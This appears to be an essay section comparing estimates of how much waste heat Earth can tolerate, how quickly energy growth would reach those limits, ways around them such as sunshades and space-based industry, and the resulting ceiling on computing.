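The lowest figure comes from *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999), which estimated how many microscopic robots the world could run. Climatologists had speculated that about 2 PW might melt the polar ice caps, and Freitas took 1 PW as a fairly liberal maximum. That would give each of ten billion people 100 kW, enough to run about 10 kg of nanorobots constantly. Freitas thought people might insist on a far stricter limit, perhaps as low as the roughly 10 TW the world was then using.

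Hein and Rudelle set a limit of 7 °C on total warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat. At around that level, some regions would start to have spells too hot and humid for people to cool themselves by sweating. If greenhouse gases caused 2 °C of warming, waste heat could cause the other 5 °C. Balbi and Lingam consider warming of 6 °C, which would harm much of life on Earth, and of 42 °C, at which the planet would eventually lose its liquid water.

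Dorian Abbot and Anup Malani, in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, set the limit at the start of a runaway greenhouse, in which warming causes further warming until the oceans evaporate. In climate models, this begins with between 10% and just over 21% more sunlight than today, equivalent to 12 to 26 PW of waste heat. Murphy instead calculates when the surface would reach the boiling point of water, using the heat-balance equation and adding a fixed 33 °C for greenhouse gases.

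The table puts these limits on a common basis, starting from 19 TW. The figure for Balbi and Lingam assumes 0.8 °C of warming per watt per square metre.

| Analysis | Limit | Heat released | Years at 2.3% a year | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | Below the level that might melt the ice caps | 1 PW | 172 | 5.7 |
| Balbi and Lingam | 6 °C of warming | 3.8 PW | 230 | 7.7 |
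| Hein and Rudelle | 5 °C from waste heat | 7.6 PW | 260 | 8.6 |
| Abbot and Malani | Runaway greenhouse | 12–26 PW | 281–313 | 9.3–10.4 |
| Murphy | Boiling point | 264 PW | 414 | 13.8 |

The highest limit is 264 times the lowest, but an economy that doubled every year would grow from the lowest to the highest in eight years. The choice of limit therefore affects how large an economy the Earth could support much more than it affects when growth would have to stop.

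Hein and Rudelle's estimate of 7.6 PW is probably too high. Their climate model gives about 0.33 °C of warming per watt per square metre, less than half the central estimate for carbon dioxide. At 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, waste heat would cause 5 °C of warming at 3.2 PW. They calculate that after 447 years of 2% growth, world output could reach about 7,000 times its 2017 level before waste heat stopped further growth. With the higher sensitivity, the maximum would be about 2,000 times the 2017 level, and the world would reach it roughly 60 years sooner.

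Those multiples also assume that output keeps growing faster than energy use, as it did from 1960 to 2015. If the two grew at the same rate, which is plausible for an economy that mostly builds machines, the 7.6 PW limit would allow only about 400-fold growth in output.

Carl Shulman's figure of a million watts per person is well above the stricter limits. It comes from harvesting 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 9 to 17 PW. If each watt delivered added a watt of heat, as with solar panels on desert, 9 PW would warm the Earth by about 14 °C and 17 PW could start a runaway greenhouse effect. Supplying this much energy safely would be impossible with fusion, and would require solar panels that reflected about as much sunlight as the surfaces they covered, many of them at sea.

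None of these dates is a forecast. Murphy uses the boiling-point date to show that extending past growth for centuries is absurd, and expects energy use to peak long before heat becomes a problem. That expectation rests partly on the end of fossil fuels and population growth, neither of which would limit an economy of robots powered by the sun or fusion.

### Ways round the limit

*Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* adds damage from waste heat to a model of economic growth and finds that growth can continue only if people do something about the heat. They could reflect more sunlight, move the heat, get more from each joule or leave the planet.

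**Reflecting sunlight.** The Earth absorbs about 122 PW of sunlight, so blocking 0.8% of it would offset 1 PW of waste heat. Aircraft could do this by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. This would require no new inventions, but it might change rainfall unpredictably, and the warming would return quickly if the spraying stopped. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that space mirrors weighing about ten million tonnes could block 2% of sunlight. They count this as room for another 3.5 PW of waste heat, but the Earth would have reflected 30% of that sunlight anyway, so the gain is about 2.4 PW.

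Freitas rejects giant sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis. That objection is convincing for large cuts in sunlight but not for a cut of 1% or 2%. A better objection is that sunshades would not delay the heat limit for long. Even if mirrors blocked all sunlight, and people and plants lived under lamps, an economy that doubled every year would reach 122 PW of waste heat only seven years after passing 1 PW.

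Spreading waste heat out protects the places where it is most concentrated, but it does not reduce the total that the planet has to radiate. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat from cities could warm whole continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100, although the world average would rise much less.

The deep ocean could store heat for a while. Heat pumped into it at 1 PW would warm all the world's seawater by 1 °C in about 175 years. The expanding water would raise sea level by more than half a metre, and marine life would suffer. If the rate of heating started at 1 PW and doubled every year, the same warming would take seven years.

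People could keep getting richer on a fixed energy supply by buying more things that take little energy. Murphy doubts that this could go on for long. If physical goods made up half of an economy that grew tenfold each century while its use of physical resources stayed the same, their share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes, even though everyone needed them and nobody could make more. One person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

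Abbot and Malani reply that a product's value doesn't depend on how much energy it takes to make. A pill that prevented dementia would be worth a great deal and take hardly any energy to make. They also calculate how much power the world would need for output to keep growing at its historical rate. They find that waste heat becomes the limit in less than 100 years if innovation gets harder as quickly as it has in a typical industry, but never becomes the limit if innovation gets harder more slowly.

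This extreme range comes partly from the form of the model. Power has a weight of only 2% in production, so if productivity falls 1% short, the world has to use about 65% more power to keep output on track. In reality, firms would accept slower growth instead, so the range is weak evidence about when heat would become a problem.

The possible savings are easier to estimate for machines. If ordinary chips reached their estimated efficiency limit, the amount of computing could double seven or eight times with no extra heat. Motors have much less room to improve because they are already 80% to 90% efficient, according to Murphy.

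Only moving energy use off the planet would allow growth to continue for long. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and room for waste heat, enough for 31 more doublings. The work that uses the energy would have to move too, because power generated in space and used on Earth still warms the Earth. Computing is best suited to this because its results weigh nothing, although computing in orbit is still expensive. Homes and farms would have to stay, and so would factories whose products were too heavy to bring back cheaply.

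Launching everything from the ground would also add some heat. Satellites with 1 PW of computing would weigh 10 to 40 billion tonnes. If each lasted five years, the rocket fuel needed to replace them would release an average of 19 to 76 TW, only 2% to 8% of the heat moved off the planet. But billions of tonnes of worn-out satellites can't burn up in the atmosphere every year, so the fleet would probably need factories in space that used material from the Moon or asteroids.

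A space economy would also have to start early. Hein and Rudelle point out that if the Earth's economy stopped growing at its limit and total output still grew by 1% a year, the space economy would be larger than the Earth's within 70 years.

### How much computing could the Earth host?

A heat limit also restricts how much computing the Earth can host:

operations per second = heat limit ÷ energy per operation

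Suppose people accept 1 PW of waste heat, which would cause 1.6 °C of warming, and all of it comes from chips. The table counts 10¹⁵ operations a second as one brain-equivalent, following Carlsmith's central estimate, and divides the total number of brain-equivalents among 8.2 billion people. The Landauer row again assumes that each operation erases 300 bits.

| Efficiency | 4-bit operations per second | Brain-equivalents per person |
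|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 |
| Human brain, at 20 W | 5 × 10²⁸ | 6,100 |
| Estimated limit for ordinary chips | 4.7 × 10³⁰ | 570,000 |
| Landauer limit | 1.2 × 10³³ | 140 million |

Real totals would be lower. Powering memory, cooling and the rest of a data centre would cut the Rubin figure by a factor of about 2.5. Generating the electricity by fusion would cut it by another factor of 2.5, to about 300 brain-equivalents per person, because most of the heat would come from the power stations. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, could raise or lower every figure in the last column by up to a hundredfold. Reversible computers could in principle exceed the last row.

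Data centres now use 55 GW, so their power could double about 14 times before it reached 1 PW. Improvements in chips could add about eight more doublings of computing. If computing kept doubling every seven months, as the total computing power of AI chips has since 2022, those 22 doublings would take about 13 years. Raising the heat limit from 1 to 10 PW would add only two more years.
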